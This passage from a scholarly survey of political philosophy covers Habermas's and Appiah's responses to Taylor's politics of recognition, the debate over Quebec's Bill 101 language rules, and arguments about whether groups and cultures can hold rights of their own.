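The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered Taylor in a long commentary for the German edition of *The Politics of Recognition*. An English translation, "Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State," appeared in the enlarged 1994 edition of Taylor and colleagues' volume, alongside a new essay by Appiah. Both men sympathized with minorities that want public respect, and Appiah agreed with Taylor that liberalism cannot be purely procedural. But both thought a government is wrong to try to ensure that a culture will have members in the future.

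### Habermas on rights and ways of life

Habermas begins with an idea that Taylor's procedural liberals would accept. Free and equal people decide to live together under law, and their constitution sets out the individual rights they must grant one another to do so. Taylor thinks that such a scheme cannot do justice to a group like the francophone Quebecers, and that the state must therefore sometimes weigh a culture's survival against uniform rights. Habermas replies that Taylor has underestimated what individual rights already require.

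Taylor attacks a view on which the law gives each person an area of free choice and the courts protect it. Habermas thinks this view leaves out half of what autonomy means. People are autonomous, in the sense he takes from Immanuel Kant, only if they can also see themselves as having made the laws they obey. He holds that nobody can say what equal liberty means in a particular case until the people affected have argued in public about which of their differences matter.

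Habermas's example is the women's movement. Formal equality let women compete for jobs and office on the same terms as men, which made the remaining inequality more obvious. Welfare states then passed special rules on pregnancy, motherhood and divorce, some of which made women's employment less secure. Habermas blames legislators and judges who relied on traditional ideas about the sexes. Women had to explain for themselves what equal treatment would involve. He argues that a theory of rights that includes this kind of politics can take account of differences between groups without giving groups rights of their own.

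Habermas then argues that people become individuals by growing up among others, in a language and customs that nobody owns privately. A state that wants to protect individuals must therefore protect the settings in which they become individuals. He borrows Kymlicka's phrase "rights to cultural membership" and accepts that equality may require subsidies, public facilities and powers of self-administration for a minority. He describes the result as an equal right of different ways of life to coexist. For a citizen, this means the chance to grow up in her cultural heritage, and to raise her children in it, without discrimination. She may also alter the heritage, ignore it or break with it. None of this depends on how good the culture is, so a Kurd in Turkey can demand respect without first showing that Kurdish poetry is excellent.

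Up to this point, Habermas's argument could also serve as a defense of Kymlicka. His objection to Taylor begins with how a culture passes from one generation to the next. He says traditions normally continue because the people whose personalities they have shaped become convinced by them and find their own reasons to take them up. A state can make this possible, but it cannot convince people on a tradition's behalf. If it guaranteed the culture's survival, it would take from the members "the very freedom to say yes or no," which they need to make the heritage their own. Later generations must be able to learn from other traditions, or to convert and leave altogether. Habermas applies this even to relatively closed groups such as the Pennsylvania Amish.

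The objection depends mostly on the claim about convincing, which fits some parts of a culture better than others. A young Catholic can decide whether to keep attending Mass, but a two-year-old in Trois-Rivières learns French from her mother simply because people speak it to her. She may not face a decision about the language until she chooses where to work or what to speak to her own children. Habermas can answer that the law must leave that later decision open. But then a rule about the language of primary schools takes away the freedom he describes only if it makes the decision much harder, which is partly a factual question about what the schools teach.

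### Why cultures differ from endangered species

Walzer had already remarked that Americans would have to curtail individual rights if they treated minorities as "endangered species." Habermas developed the comparison into an argument. Conservationists can save a population of wolves by protecting its habitat and managing its breeding, whether or not the wolves value being wolves. But a tradition needs people who understand it and think it worth continuing. If officials merely get people to perform its practices without that understanding or commitment, the tradition has arguably ended already.

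Habermas argues, on moral grounds, that people protect a way of life for the sake of those whose identities it forms, so it would defeat the purpose to bind those people in order to preserve it. Someone who thinks that species and cultures have value in themselves will not accept this premise. The rest of his case is historical. The ways of life of farm laborers and early factory workers disappeared as Europe modernized, and not all of them had committed defenders. Nineteenth-century urban culture was rich enough to inspire some resistance, but it could keep a few of its features only by changing. Immigrant groups often revive old customs when they are pressured to assimilate, then develop a way of life unlike that of either the old country or the new majority. Habermas concludes that criticism, contact with strangers and even the departure of members strengthen modern cultures. He thinks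 fundamentalists who try to stop a way of life from changing are imitating one that has already broken down.

The historical argument is weak against Quebec's language laws, because Bill 101 came soon after the Quiet Revolution and did not try to reverse the changes francophones had made to their society. Taylor can want there always to be a French-speaking society in Quebec without wanting it to stay as it is, although his phrase about preserving distinctness "not just now but forever," which Habermas quotes against him, does suggest a culture kept in a fixed state. The historical argument is also in some tension with the moral objection. The moral objection matters because survival laws may work. If compulsion could never keep a culture alive, such laws would be a waste of money and the objection would hardly matter.

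### What a state may still do

Habermas thinks every legal system expresses a way of life as well as a set of basic rights, because a legislature makes law for a particular population with a particular history. He therefore does not ask the state to be culturally neutral. His examples of decisions that affect how a nation understands itself include the choice of an official language, the curriculum of public schools, and the institutional guarantees that Germany gives its Christian churches despite freedom of religion. In his view, citizens may debate which traditions to continue and may write a shared conception of the good into their general laws, but they may not privilege one way of life at the expense of others in the same state.

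Habermas also has no objection to giving Quebec more power. Moving a decision from Ottawa to Quebec City changes who takes part in it, and because francophones are a minority in Canada but a majority in the province, the same democratic procedure will produce different decisions. He thinks the Canadian debate is about how many powers to transfer, not about the principle of equal rights. But that principle also applies inside Quebec. A culturally autonomous Quebec would have replaced an English majority culture with a French one, and it would owe its own minorities the coexistence that francophones had demanded from Canada.

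Habermas says Indigenous peoples can also appeal to special moral reasons arising from the history of a country that the majority culture has appropriated, and he says something similar about the long-suppressed cultures of former slaves. *Recognition and Cultural Membership* (1995), a review of Taylor's volume, adds a practical reason. Aboriginal ways of life often need land, and without special rights other people can outbid or outvote the community over its use. Neither reason applies easily to francophone Quebecers, whose ancestors were colonists as well as a conquered people, and whose language does not depend on any particular use of land.

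Immigrants raise the hardest question for Quebec. Habermas argues that a state may expect newcomers to accept the principles of the constitution and join in the country's political culture, but may not require them to adopt the majority's customs and way of life, as Prussia tried to do with Polish immigrants under Bismarck. He accepts that immigration will therefore change the identity of the political community over time. A common language is part of both the political culture and the majority's way of life. A Greek immigrant in Montreal needs French to follow an election campaign, so a government can teach it to her as part of the political culture. Her children will also absorb songs, jokes and loyalties with the language, as Quebec's government hoped.

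### Appiah on imposing a way of life

Appiah agrees with Taylor that a state may sometimes pursue collective goals, but he denies that it may pursue the indefinite survival of a culture. Those who want French Canadian identity to survive want their own descendants to carry it on, and Appiah doubts that a government can pursue this aim while respecting the descendants' autonomy.

Appiah argues from the case of parents of Indian origin in Britain who want their daughters to accept arranged marriages. When a daughter resists, liberals take her side, because they care more about her autonomy than about her parents' wish to see the custom continue. He thinks the same must hold when a whole generation wants to impose a form of life on the next one, since parents have no more authority over a dissenting daughter when a million others share their wish. He thinks it holds even more strongly when a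 generation wants to impose that form of life on generations after the next.

The comparison shows clearly that sincere attachment to a custom gives nobody the right to another person's participation in it, but it fits language law less well. The daughter is old enough to have plans of her own, and a marriage settles much of the rest of her life. A six-year-old who enters a French school has no settled plan for the law to override, and she can still grow up to marry whom she likes, read what she likes and move to Vancouver. Appiah would have to show that the schooling itself closes off choices that matter, or that the government's motive makes it wrong.

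Large collective identities come with what Appiah calls scripts, stories about how a person of that kind lives, which people use to plan and make sense of their lives. Black and gay Americans replaced humiliating scripts with proud ones. Appiah, who writes as a gay black man, says he would choose the new scripts over the old. But when people demand respect specifically as blacks or as gays, they create expectations about the proper way to be black or gay, which make it harder for someone to treat his skin color as a personal matter. Appiah asks whether this exchanges one kind of tyranny for another. He sees the same danger in Quebec. Requiring people who are "ethnically" francophone to have their children taught in French, he writes, "steps over a boundary," and he thinks it is in some sense the same boundary that people cross when they demand that he organize his life around his race or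 sexuality.

Appiah then complicates his objection. He admits that survival is compatible with autonomy in principle, since otherwise every liberal society would die out in a generation. A culture can last because the descendants want to keep it. But what they want depends on how adults raised them. Children don't start with their own values or a finished self that would emerge if everyone left them alone, so adults have to help them make themselves, and can only do so according to the adults' values. Governments run most schools, so the state inevitably takes part. Appiah approves of this, and wants the state to protect children's developing autonomy against parents, churches and communities. He also wants schools to teach more than respect for liberal procedures, because children who learned nothing else might grow up with convictions that conflict with liberalism.

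### Who shapes the children

Taylor's defenders can build on this admission. If all adults form children according to their own values, Quebec's schools cannot be faulted for forming French-speakers. Ontario's schools produce English-speakers just as reliably, but they attract less notice because the children of immigrants to Toronto would learn English anyway, so the province needs no controversial law. Public education everywhere creates members of a community, as Taylor says survival policies do.

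Blanchard (2004), in *Community, Politics and Language*, makes a similar reply to Habermas, who hopes that citizens will unite around constitutional principles, which he calls constitutional patriotism. Blanchard objects that these civic loyalties are still loyalties to a particular community. He tries to show that Habermas's own theory can allow for recognizing groups. On his account, speakers understand one another because a linguistic community settles what words mean and can revise its decisions, much as dictionary makers do. He concludes that a democracy that works through public argument already relies on the authority of such communities and ought to recognize them. This argument gives a state some reason to acknowledge its existing language communities, but no reason to ensure that any one of them will exist in a hundred years, since public argument could continue in another language.

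Habermas can accept that every state shapes its citizens and still distinguish between ways of doing it. A school can prepare its pupils to judge the tradition they grew up in, or it can try to make them unable to imagine leaving it. The language of instruction does not determine which it does. A French school that teaches good English and honest history equips its pupils to reject their tradition, while an English school run by a sect that hides the outside world does not, even though it uses the language of the majority. Whether a school prepares pupils to judge their tradition is a better test than whether the state has influenced their preferences, and a French-language school system can pass it.

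A further reply is that when the state does nothing, children still grow up under the influence of employers, television and the family next door. In Montreal before 1977 these influences favored English, largely because English led to better jobs. An Italian father who chose an English school was responding sensibly to wages he had no part in setting, so his choice is weak evidence of which language he would have preferred if both had led to equal pay. Habermas could readily accept this, because he insists elsewhere in the essay that equal legal freedom can be worth little to people who lack the means to use it. A francophone's freedom to say yes to French, for example, would be worth little if speaking French kept her out of every senior post.

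When one generation declines to pass on its language, it can also take away the next generation's chance to live in it. Suppose all the francophone parents of 1980 had raised their children in English. A granddaughter who wanted to live in French could take an evening course in 2030, but she could not find a town where people used the language every day. Anyone who cares about the freedom of descendants therefore has some reason to keep a culture going. That reason calls only for enough speakers to sustain a working society, and does not require any particular child to be one of them. It also applies to English, which the granddaughter may want as well, so it supports schools that make children fluent in both languages more strongly than rules meant to ensure that they go on to live in French.

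### Waldron's cosmopolitan

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the assumption that people need a culture of their own. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), he took an image of the modern self from "In Good Faith," the essay in which the novelist Salman Rushdie defended *The Satanic Verses* and celebrated mixture and impurity. Waldron's cosmopolitan may live in one city all his life, but he takes his food, music, political causes and religious ideas from all over the world and does not feel lost. Waldron argues that if such people can live well, nobody strictly needs immersion in a single culture, though many people enjoy it.

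Kymlicka had claimed that people can choose only among options that their culture makes meaningful. Waldron grants that options need cultural meaning but denies that one culture must supply all of it. Kymlicka's argument could not easily accommodate the Montreal teenager who can draw on Italian, French and English, but Waldron treats her as an ordinary case. He also shares Habermas's suspicion of preserving cultures artificially, since cultures have always changed by borrowing from one another. Waldron warns that communitarian ideas which sound cozy in a book can be dangerous in practice, where "communities do not come ready-packaged" and the loyalties that hold them together include ancient hatreds of neighbors.

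*Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, a critique of Kymlicka, draws on Waldron to develop the objection from freedom. Kymlicka wants people to be able to examine their beliefs in the light of what their culture can provide. The critique argues that a person can fully evaluate her values only if she can compare them with those of other cultures. Rawls required that citizens be able to revise their ideas of the good on reasonable grounds, but he did not say that those grounds must come from their own culture. If the purpose of protecting a culture is to help people choose, exposure to several cultures may serve that purpose better than security in one.

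In *Multicultural Citizenship*, Kymlicka answered that an American who eats Chinese food and reads German fairy tales to her children is enjoying the variety within the English-speaking society of the United States, not moving between cultures. This seems right about much of what Waldron describes. His cosmopolitan can draw on many cultures because he reads their books in translation and his bank, doctor and local government all use a language he knows. A Quebec mechanic who speaks only French would lose access to such institutions in his own language if public life changed to English. The cosmopolitan's life is therefore weak evidence against the need for a common language, though it is good evidence against the need for a common set of customs.

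Waldron's objection is weaker against Taylor than against Kymlicka, because Taylor never based the case for survival on need. People may want a farm to stay in the family even if they could all live comfortably elsewhere. But wanting something gives people a weaker claim on others than needing it does. A Greek immigrant might accept some inconvenience so that her neighbors can live in the only language they know, but she can reasonably ask why she should accept as much so that their great-grandchildren will speak it too.

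### Réaume's alternative of linguistic security

In her 1991 essay "The Constitutional Protection of Language: Survival or Security?", Denise Réaume, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, developed a distinction that the philosopher Leslie Green had drawn in 1987. She objected that if the speakers of one language have a right to its survival, the speakers of every other language have the same right, and nothing in the idea of survival explains whose claim should prevail when they conflict. Such a right would also impose duties on people with cultural ambitions of their own. Réaume thought the law should instead protect people who speak a language now from unfair pressure to give it up, without guaranteeing that later generations will speak it. If current speakers abandon the language without such pressure, nobody has violated their rights.

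Security in this sense demands more than tolerance. Réaume, in *The Demise of the Political Compromise Doctrine* (2002), explains that people should not be penalized or publicly scorned for using their language. They should also be able to use it in a substantial range of settings without being unduly held back in the rest of their lives. Courts, schools and government offices matter because a community that never encounters its own language there will feel that public institutions belong to someone else. Réaume thinks members of the minority should provide many of these services themselves.

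Réaume stresses that a language matters to its speakers as more than a means of communication. In *Boudreau*, a New Brunswick case, prosecutors relied on a breath-test certificate written in English, and the accused objected that this infringed his rights as an Acadian, a member of the province's French-speaking minority. The trial judge rejected the objection, noting that he had never claimed not to understand the certificate. Réaume thinks this reasoning misses why language rights exist. A bilingual driver may insist on speaking French with a police officer because she identifies with the language as an inheritance her community has made, and equal respect for her community requires the officer to oblige. On this view, French has value beyond its usefulness, but it is still valuable to the people who speak it.

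Réaume and Green (1989), in *Education and Linguistic Security in the Charter*, had interpreted the schooling rights in section 23 of the Canadian Charter in the same way. They argue that the purpose of these rights is linguistic security, and they use that purpose to explain why the rights apply only where there are enough children. A constitutional guarantee of survival would fit this condition badly, since a language is in most danger where very few children belong to the community.

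Security has an obvious drawback for anyone who shares Taylor's aim. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a government can serve every living speaker well while the number of speakers falls by more than a quarter in each generation. Réaume's proposal would allow that decline if it came about fairly, but it is hard to say when a decline is fair. English attracts Quebecers partly because most of the continent speaks it, and nobody intends this as pressure. If the size of the English-speaking market counts as unfair, speakers of French are entitled to almost everything in Bill 101. If only insults, bans and discriminatory hiring count, they are entitled to far less, and French might slowly disappear without anyone wronging its speakers. Réaume's condition that using the language should not *unduly* hold a person back falls somewhere between these positions, and reasonable people will apply it differently.

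### Guarantees and support

Habermas and Appiah both object to guaranteeing a culture's survival, but Taylor may not be asking for a guarantee. He wants measures that ensure survival, but he would keep them within the limits of fundamental rights and would only sometimes put survival first. Under these limits the culture may not survive despite the government's efforts, so the government is pursuing survival without promising to secure it by whatever means necessary.

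The difference appears when a government's policy begins to fail. In the earlier invented example, a group of a million held its size when 90 percent of its own children kept the language and 80 percent of the newcomers' children joined. If only 85 percent of its own children keep the language, the group must recruit about 91 percent of the newcomers' children to hold its size. If only 80 percent do, even recruiting every newcomer's child leaves the group 10,000 short. A government that had guaranteed the group's size would then have to stop more of the speakers' own children from leaving, with tighter restrictions as more of them wanted to go.

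A government that only supports the language can decide in advance what it is willing to do. It might pay for schools and theaters, require employers to serve customers in French, and publish the results each year. If people still stop using the language, the government can try to make it more attractive or accept the outcome, but it will not restrict liberties further in response. The freedom objection is decisive against the guarantee but much weaker against this kind of support, which leaves members free to give up the language.

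Alan Patten has since described the choice more exactly. He observes that some people think it obvious that treating citizens equally means ensuring the equal survival and success of their cultures, and that countries such as Canada, Belgium and Spain seem to act on this conviction to some degree. In *Cultural Success* (2008), he distinguishes two ways of understanding it. Cultural rights might have a culture's success as their purpose, or they might be rights to that success. On the first understanding, a group can receive everything it is entitled to and still see its culture decline, just as a candidate can lose a fair election. On the second, a group whose culture is failing does not fully enjoy its rights, however fairly everyone has behaved. Habermas's objection counts against this second understanding.

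Appiah would probably not accept this as a complete answer. He ends his essay by saying that "there is no bright line" between the politics of recognition and the politics of compulsion, and many policies fall between paying for a theater and forbidding people to leave. Quebec closed most English schools to most families, but students still learned English as a subject and families could still leave the province. Whether that is support or compulsion depends on how hard it makes the alternative, and for whom.

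### The schooling, workplace and sign rules

The rules in Bill 101 are a harder test of the four philosophers' views than their general principles are, but the philosophers say surprisingly little about these rules. Habermas describes all three without judging them. Appiah condemns the schooling rule as it applies to francophones. Taylor comes close to judging the sign rule when he denies that choosing the language of commercial signs is a fundamental right. The other entries in the table, including all of Kymlicka's, are inferences from what the philosophers say elsewhere. The sign rule is the French-only version of 1977.

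| Rule | Kymlicka | Taylor | Habermas | Appiah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French schooling | Accepts for immigrants, doubtful for francophones (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts French as the normal school language, doubtful about closing English schools to families who want them (inferred) | Rejects for francophones (stated); open for immigrants (inferred) |
| French at work | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts, if minorities keep equal rights (inferred) | Probably accepts (inferred) |
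| French-only signs | Rejects the ban on other languages (inferred) | Accepts in principle (partly stated) | Rejects the ban on other languages (inferred) | Probably rejects the ban (weakly inferred) |

The workplace rules are the easiest to defend. They protect a living worker from dismissal because he speaks only French, which is enough for Kymlicka, and they help the language last, which matters to Taylor. Habermas allows a political community to choose the language of its public life, and his distinction between legal and actual equality supports laws that make French usable at work. Appiah's objection to a generation imposing an identity on its children doesn't apply, because these rules bind employers. Although a small English-speaking firm bears a real cost in translating its manuals, and Habermas would want its owners to have had a say in the law, nobody has to become a francophone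 to comply.

They disagree more about signs. Kymlicka can justify requiring French on every sign, because francophones need to be able to read them and to see that their language counts, but he has little reason to forbid English underneath. Habermas would see such a ban as privileging one group's way of life at the expense of another's. Appiah barely discusses the subject in his essay, beyond expressing a general dislike of official scripts. Taylor classes the choice of language on signs as a privilege and thinks survival can justify restricting it. *Recognition and Cultural Membership* draws on Taylor's own philosophy of language to criticize this view. He has long argued that different languages let people express different things. A sign reading "Weinrib's Cream Cheese" carries associations that its French translation does not fully convey, so it is hard to see why the choice between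 them should fall outside freedom of expression.

The schooling rule is the most effective of the three and the most disputed. Taylor uses it to explain what collective goals involve, and his readiness to create future members implies that he accepts it, though Appiah writes only that he "gathers" this is Taylor's view. Kymlicka can justify the rule more easily for immigrant children, since he expects immigrants to join the society around them. But the rule also limits francophone parents for the sake of the group's future, which does not count as a reason in his theory.

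Habermas's theory gives reasons both for and against Bill 101. Francophones helped elect the government that passed the law, so many of the parents it bound could regard themselves as its authors. The school system also left anglophones their own schools, as coexistence requires. But many newly arrived parents could not yet vote, and none of the children could. Habermas forbids a state to assimilate newcomers for the sake of the majority's way of life. He should therefore object if the law sent newcomers to French schools for that purpose, but he can accept it if the purpose was to let them take part in a common public life. Bill 101's drafters had both purposes, and his theory does not specify how to judge a single rule that serves a permitted aim and a forbidden one.

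Appiah's verdict fits the law less closely than he implies. He speaks of a demand on people who are "ethnically" francophone, but the law went by a parent's schooling, not descent. Most francophone parents had gone to French schools, so among francophones the law still matched descent fairly closely, and his complaint about inherited scripts has force for them. It has much less force for the Greek child, since nobody was demanding that she be loyal to her ancestors. Her family would have to object instead that the province had chosen her future language, which an English school would also have done.

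## Whether a group can have interests of its own, 1984 to 2012

Habermas argued that people protect a way of life for the sake of those whose identities it forms. Defenders of the group-interest view reject that premise. If a people or a culture has a good of its own, a francophone family that switches to English may harm the group itself as well as the hopes of the family's neighbors. A legislature would then have another reason to stop the family that neither Habermas nor Appiah took into account.

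From the mid-1980s, philosophers and legal scholars mostly examined whether a group can have interests of its own by asking whether groups can hold rights, and they had companies and trade unions in mind as often as peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* defines a group right as one that a group holds as a group, not one that its members hold individually. A right to fish in certain waters can belong to each Cree fisher individually even if only Cree people have it, whereas a Cree right to self-government would belong only to the Cree as a group.

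### Choice, interests and organized groups

Most philosophers explain rights in one of two ways, and the theory they accept largely settles which groups can have rights. On the choice theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty. A woman who has lent her brother a hundred dollars has a right to repayment because she can insist on it or let him off. Only beings that can choose have rights on this theory. On the interest theory, a right protects something that is good for its holder, who need not control anything. A newborn cannot demand food or waive her claim to it, so she has a right to be fed only on the interest theory. Corlett (1994), in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights*, counts this against the choice theory and suggests that groups with no way of making decisions might likewise have rights based on their interests.

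The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most widely used version of the interest theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his definition, a being has a right when two conditions hold: it is the kind of being that can have rights, and some part of its well-being gives a strong enough reason, all else equal, to place someone else under a duty. Because the definition leaves open which beings can have rights, people who disagree about whether groups can have them can all accept it.

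Two years earlier the American philosopher Peter French had argued that an organized group such as a company can be a full moral person, with rights as well as duties. He distinguished aggregates, such as the people waiting at a bus stop, from what he called conglomerates, such as the Red Cross or the Gulf Oil Corporation. Any claim about the rights or responsibilities of an aggregate is really about the individuals in it. A conglomerate has offices, rules and a procedure for making decisions, and it remains the same organization as people join and leave. If Gulf Oil pollutes a bay, the company must clean it up even if every manager involved has since retired. French argued that such a company counts as a moral person because it can form plans and revise them in response to moral criticism.

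A language community fits neither of French's categories well. Unlike a bus queue, francophone Quebecers remain the same group as some members die and others are born, but they have no offices and no rules for deciding what francophones will do. His argument therefore supports moral standing for an oil company but not for French Canada. The interest theory can include more groups. Keith Graham pointed out that a group might flourish, or suffer injustice, without being able to act. Defenders of rights for cultures have mostly relied on the interest theory, so they must explain what the group's interests are and why they matter.

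### Whether communities matter apart from their members

Michael Hartney argued in 1991 that no such explanation could succeed. He defended what he called value-individualism, the view that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value." He thought that communities matter a great deal, but only for what they contribute to those lives, so they have no moral rights of their own.

Hartney separated this claim from the question of whether groups are more than their members. In a passage that Corlett quotes, he observes that most things in the universe are not human beings, but that this does not mean they have value apart from human lives. A mountain is not a collection of people, yet someone can consistently think it matters only because people climb it, farm it or enjoy looking at it. Proving that a group is more than its members therefore does not show that it matters in itself.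 Hartney could grant Taylor that a language is irreducibly social and still deny that it matters apart from its speakers.

This removes much confusion, but the premise is open to challenge. As Hartney words it, a dog's suffering has no ultimate value either. Christian List and Philip Pettit later accepted a broader version, on which something is good only if it is good for human beings or other sentient creatures. This version is more plausible, and it suggests a reason for excluding groups, namely that nothing can matter for its own sake unless it can feel. In a culture, only the members can feel. Anyone who already believes that peoples matter in themselves can ask why feeling should be the test, and Hartney has no further argument that would persuade them.

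Michael McDonald took the communities' side in the same issue of the *Canadian Journal of Law and Jurisprudence*. He held that people form a group, for moral purposes, when they share an understanding that common norms bind them to one another. A common language or history may encourage that understanding but does not replace it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDonald also thought such a group can have interests beyond the sum of its members' interests, so others can harm it or treat it unjustly as a group.

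McDonald and Hartney would disagree about a hypothetical case in which a government wants the land of a religious farming colony and pays every family twice what its share is worth. The families settle in different towns, where they live more comfortably, and the colony ceases to exist. McDonald can say that the government has harmed the colony, whatever the families gained. Hartney would say that if the families miss their shared life, the money has not made up for everything they lost, and the loss is theirs. If they do not miss it and are better off in every other way, he would see nothing to regret. McDonald's view has an advantage only if there is some loss beyond everything the families lost, including their attachment to one another. Most people's sense that the colony was wronged probably comes from doubting that the families could be so content.

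### Rights that members hold jointly

Some defenders of group rights accept Hartney's premise but deny his conclusion. In 1999 the British political theorist Peter Jones distinguished two conceptions of a group right. On the corporate conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the collective conception, the members hold the right together, though none holds it alone, and the right's moral basis lies entirely in them.

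Raz had already supplied the theory behind the collective conception. He thought a collective right exists if human interests justify imposing a duty, if people have those interests in a public good as members of a group, and if no single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty. A public good is available to everyone in the group, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pedestrians in a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's safety may not oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the safety of a hundred thousand might. The pedestrians would then have a right together that none of them had alone, even though they are not organized and share only an interest in crossing the road safely.

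The same reasoning can give a linguistic minority a right to schools and courts in its language. It suits liberals because it does not require treating the group as a separate being with moral standing. It also limits what the group may do, since, as Boileau (2024) notes, when liberals base collective rights on individuals' well-being, nobody can use those rights to force members into a particular practice.

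On Raz's account, the number of people with an interest affects both whether the right exists and how strong it is, which is awkward for small cultures. Suppose each speaker's interest in French-language courts counts for one unit and the burden of providing the courts counts for 500,000. In the earlier invented example of a million speakers who recruit nobody, the speakers would still have the right after two generations, when 518,400 remained, and would lose it in the third, when 373,248 remained. The burden might be smaller with fewer speakers, and each might need the courts more, but unless one of these effects is large, the right disappears as the language becomes endangered. This result is defensible if the purpose is to serve speakers, but it makes the collective conception a poor basis for a claim to survival.

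### Preda's dilemma

Preda (2013), in *Group rights and shared interests*, argues that the collective conception is unstable. It assumes that one cyclist's interest in a cycle path is too weak to oblige the city to build it, so the fact that many cyclists share the interest must add something. Sharing might make each cyclist's interest weightier, but Preda sees no reason why it should. She compares a shared interest to an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, which gets louder but remains the same note. If sharing instead produced a new interest beyond the cyclists' separate ones, that interest would belong to the group as a unit, and the collective conception would become the corporate one.

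The remaining possibility is that many small interests together outweigh the cost. Preda accepts that this can justify a duty to build the path, but denies that it makes the cyclists joint holders of a right. People who sue a polluter in a class action combine their complaints, but each has her own right to clean air. A group right also explains little here, since one must establish the city's duty by adding up benefits before attaching a right to it, whereas Raz wanted rights to explain duties.

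Languages may seem different, because nobody can enjoy one alone. Denise Réaume had proposed in 1988 that groups have rights to "participatory goods," which consist in taking part in something with others, such as a conversation or a party. Preda replies that many people in Ireland speak Irish reasonably well and have an interest in its future, yet use English every day. If Irish speakers jointly have a right that Irish speakers take part in the language, each reluctant speaker has a right against herself, which makes no sense. If only the active speakers have the right, it is a claim by some members against others and no longer belongs to the whole community. Réaume did not want to coerce reluctant speakers and proposed rights against outsiders, such as a right to schooling in the language. Preda answers that these are claims to resources, which can be divided into individual shares.

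Because interests that members share support only individual rights, a defender of group rights must appeal to an interest that belongs to the group itself. The group must then have moral standing, and its interests may conflict with those of its members. Preda suspects that many political arguments rely on such an interest, usually in the group's own survival. She does not claim that groups have one, and she thinks the choice theory offers a less troublesome account of the rights of organized groups.

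Her treatment of outsiders' duties seems too quick. A province either publishes its laws in French or it doesn't, and the benefit can't be divided among individual francophones. But she could say that each francophone has an individual right to French-language laws, provided there are enough other francophones, without giving up anything important. Whether Preda or Jones is right matters to lawyers, who need to know who may bring a case. It matters less to whether a culture has interests, because on both accounts all the interests that justify the duty belong to people. The Irish case is more damaging to the survival view. A language survives only if people use it, and a survival policy is aimed largely at people who would rather not, whom a right held jointly by all speakers cannot justify compelling.

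### Group agents, and why a culture is not one

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit offered an account of how a group might have a mind of its own. They count a group as an agent if it can form beliefs and goals, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. They argue that its attitudes depend on its members' attitudes but do not simply reproduce them. For example, suppose three members of a church council must decide whether to close the parish school, and they agree to do so only if enrollment is too low and the building is unsafe.

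| Council member | Is enrollment too low? | Is the building unsafe? | Should the school close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers are not, because a majority accepts each condition for closing the school and a majority also thinks it should stay open. To be consistent, the council must depart from the majority on at least one question. It might close the school even though two of its three members oppose closing it. Polling the members about closure would then not reveal the council's position on it.

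An agent in this sense need not have rights, since a simple robot might count as one. List and Pettit reserve rights for agents that can take on obligations and hold others to theirs, as companies and churches can. But they think nothing is good unless it is good for some sentient being, so they would give groups only rights that benefit individuals. Even though their account allows groups to have minds, it implies that a group's survival has no value in itself.

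A group agent also may not always have an interest in surviving. A committee formed to build a bridge has achieved its purpose when the bridge opens, but a church that aims to preach until the end of the world has to last until then. An organization's interest in surviving depends on its purposes, which its founders wrote down and its members can usually amend.

A culture has no comparable purposes because it has no procedure for adopting them. A company's board can vote to sell the business, and a church synod can revise a creed, but no meeting of French speakers can decide that French will stop borrowing English words. The Académie française issues rulings on such borrowing, but speakers ignore them when they like. A language changes through many separate choices by parents, employers and teenagers, few of whom are thinking about the language. Quebec's legislature cannot decide for French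 speakers as a group either, because it acts for all the province's citizens, including those who speak English, and has no authority over francophones in Ontario. A Cree band council has a better claim to speak for its people, but it cannot decide how they will tell a story or comfort a child.

On the choice theory, therefore, neither a culture nor an unorganized ethnic or linguistic group can have rights, as Preda argued in a 2012 article, though organized groups such as Quebec or a Cree band can. On the interest theory a culture might still have rights, but they would be strange. Shareholders can wind up a company and a creditor can forgive a debt, but if Quebecers owed French culture its survival, nobody could release them from that duty. Nobody could say with authority what the culture's interests were either, so bishops, nationalists and language officials could claim that those interests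 matched their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar worry that group rights in practice strengthen conservative elites against the people whom the tradition has kept subordinate.

### Group interests without group minds

Dwight Newman, a Canadian legal scholar, thinks a group can have interests without being the kind of agent List and Pettit describe. In *Community and Collective Rights* (2011), he calls a group a "collectivity" if it has defining values and a membership structure and remains the same group as its members change. Hockey teams, churches and cultural groups all qualify. A collectivity has an interest in whatever makes its life as a collectivity go better. For example, a sports club that aims to win matches has an interest in dropping a player who has lost his form. As a member, the player shares that interest even though he would much rather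 play, but he has it only because the club had it first.

Newman (2013), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, gives an example closer to Quebec. When a linguistic minority gains control of its schools, most members get little from it directly and many get extra work. But the community flourishes in the longer term. Because the community is part of its members' lives, their lives go better too. Newman calls this interest primarily collective and only secondarily individual. He still insists that individual well-being is what ultimately matters, and that a group's claims on its members are legitimate only if they serve the members' interests.

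The interests Newman describes are irreducible only in a limited sense. One cannot explain why the school board is good for a particular mother without first explaining why it is good for the community. But the community's good matters because it becomes part of lives like hers, so Hartney could accept the whole description as an account of how complicated individual interests can be. Vinit Haksar (1998) had already held, in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, that groups have rights that do not reduce to those of individuals, but that individuals' interests ultimately justify these group rights.

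Newman's view has practical consequences that Kymlicka would resist. He discusses an Indigenous language that is in danger partly because members decline to study it and prefer the economic benefits of another language. Newman would not rule out imposing requirements on members if these could save the language, though he thinks they might be unjustifiable if it will die anyway. His own condition requires him to show that the requirements serve the members over the long term. This is plausible for members who would later regret the loss, but harder to show for children who have yet to learn the language. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, recalls that Jewish immigrants to America from eastern Europe had an interest in Yiddish newspapers, while their children mostly became English readers with no interest in Yiddish material. A policy that made the children Yiddish readers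 would have created the need it then met.

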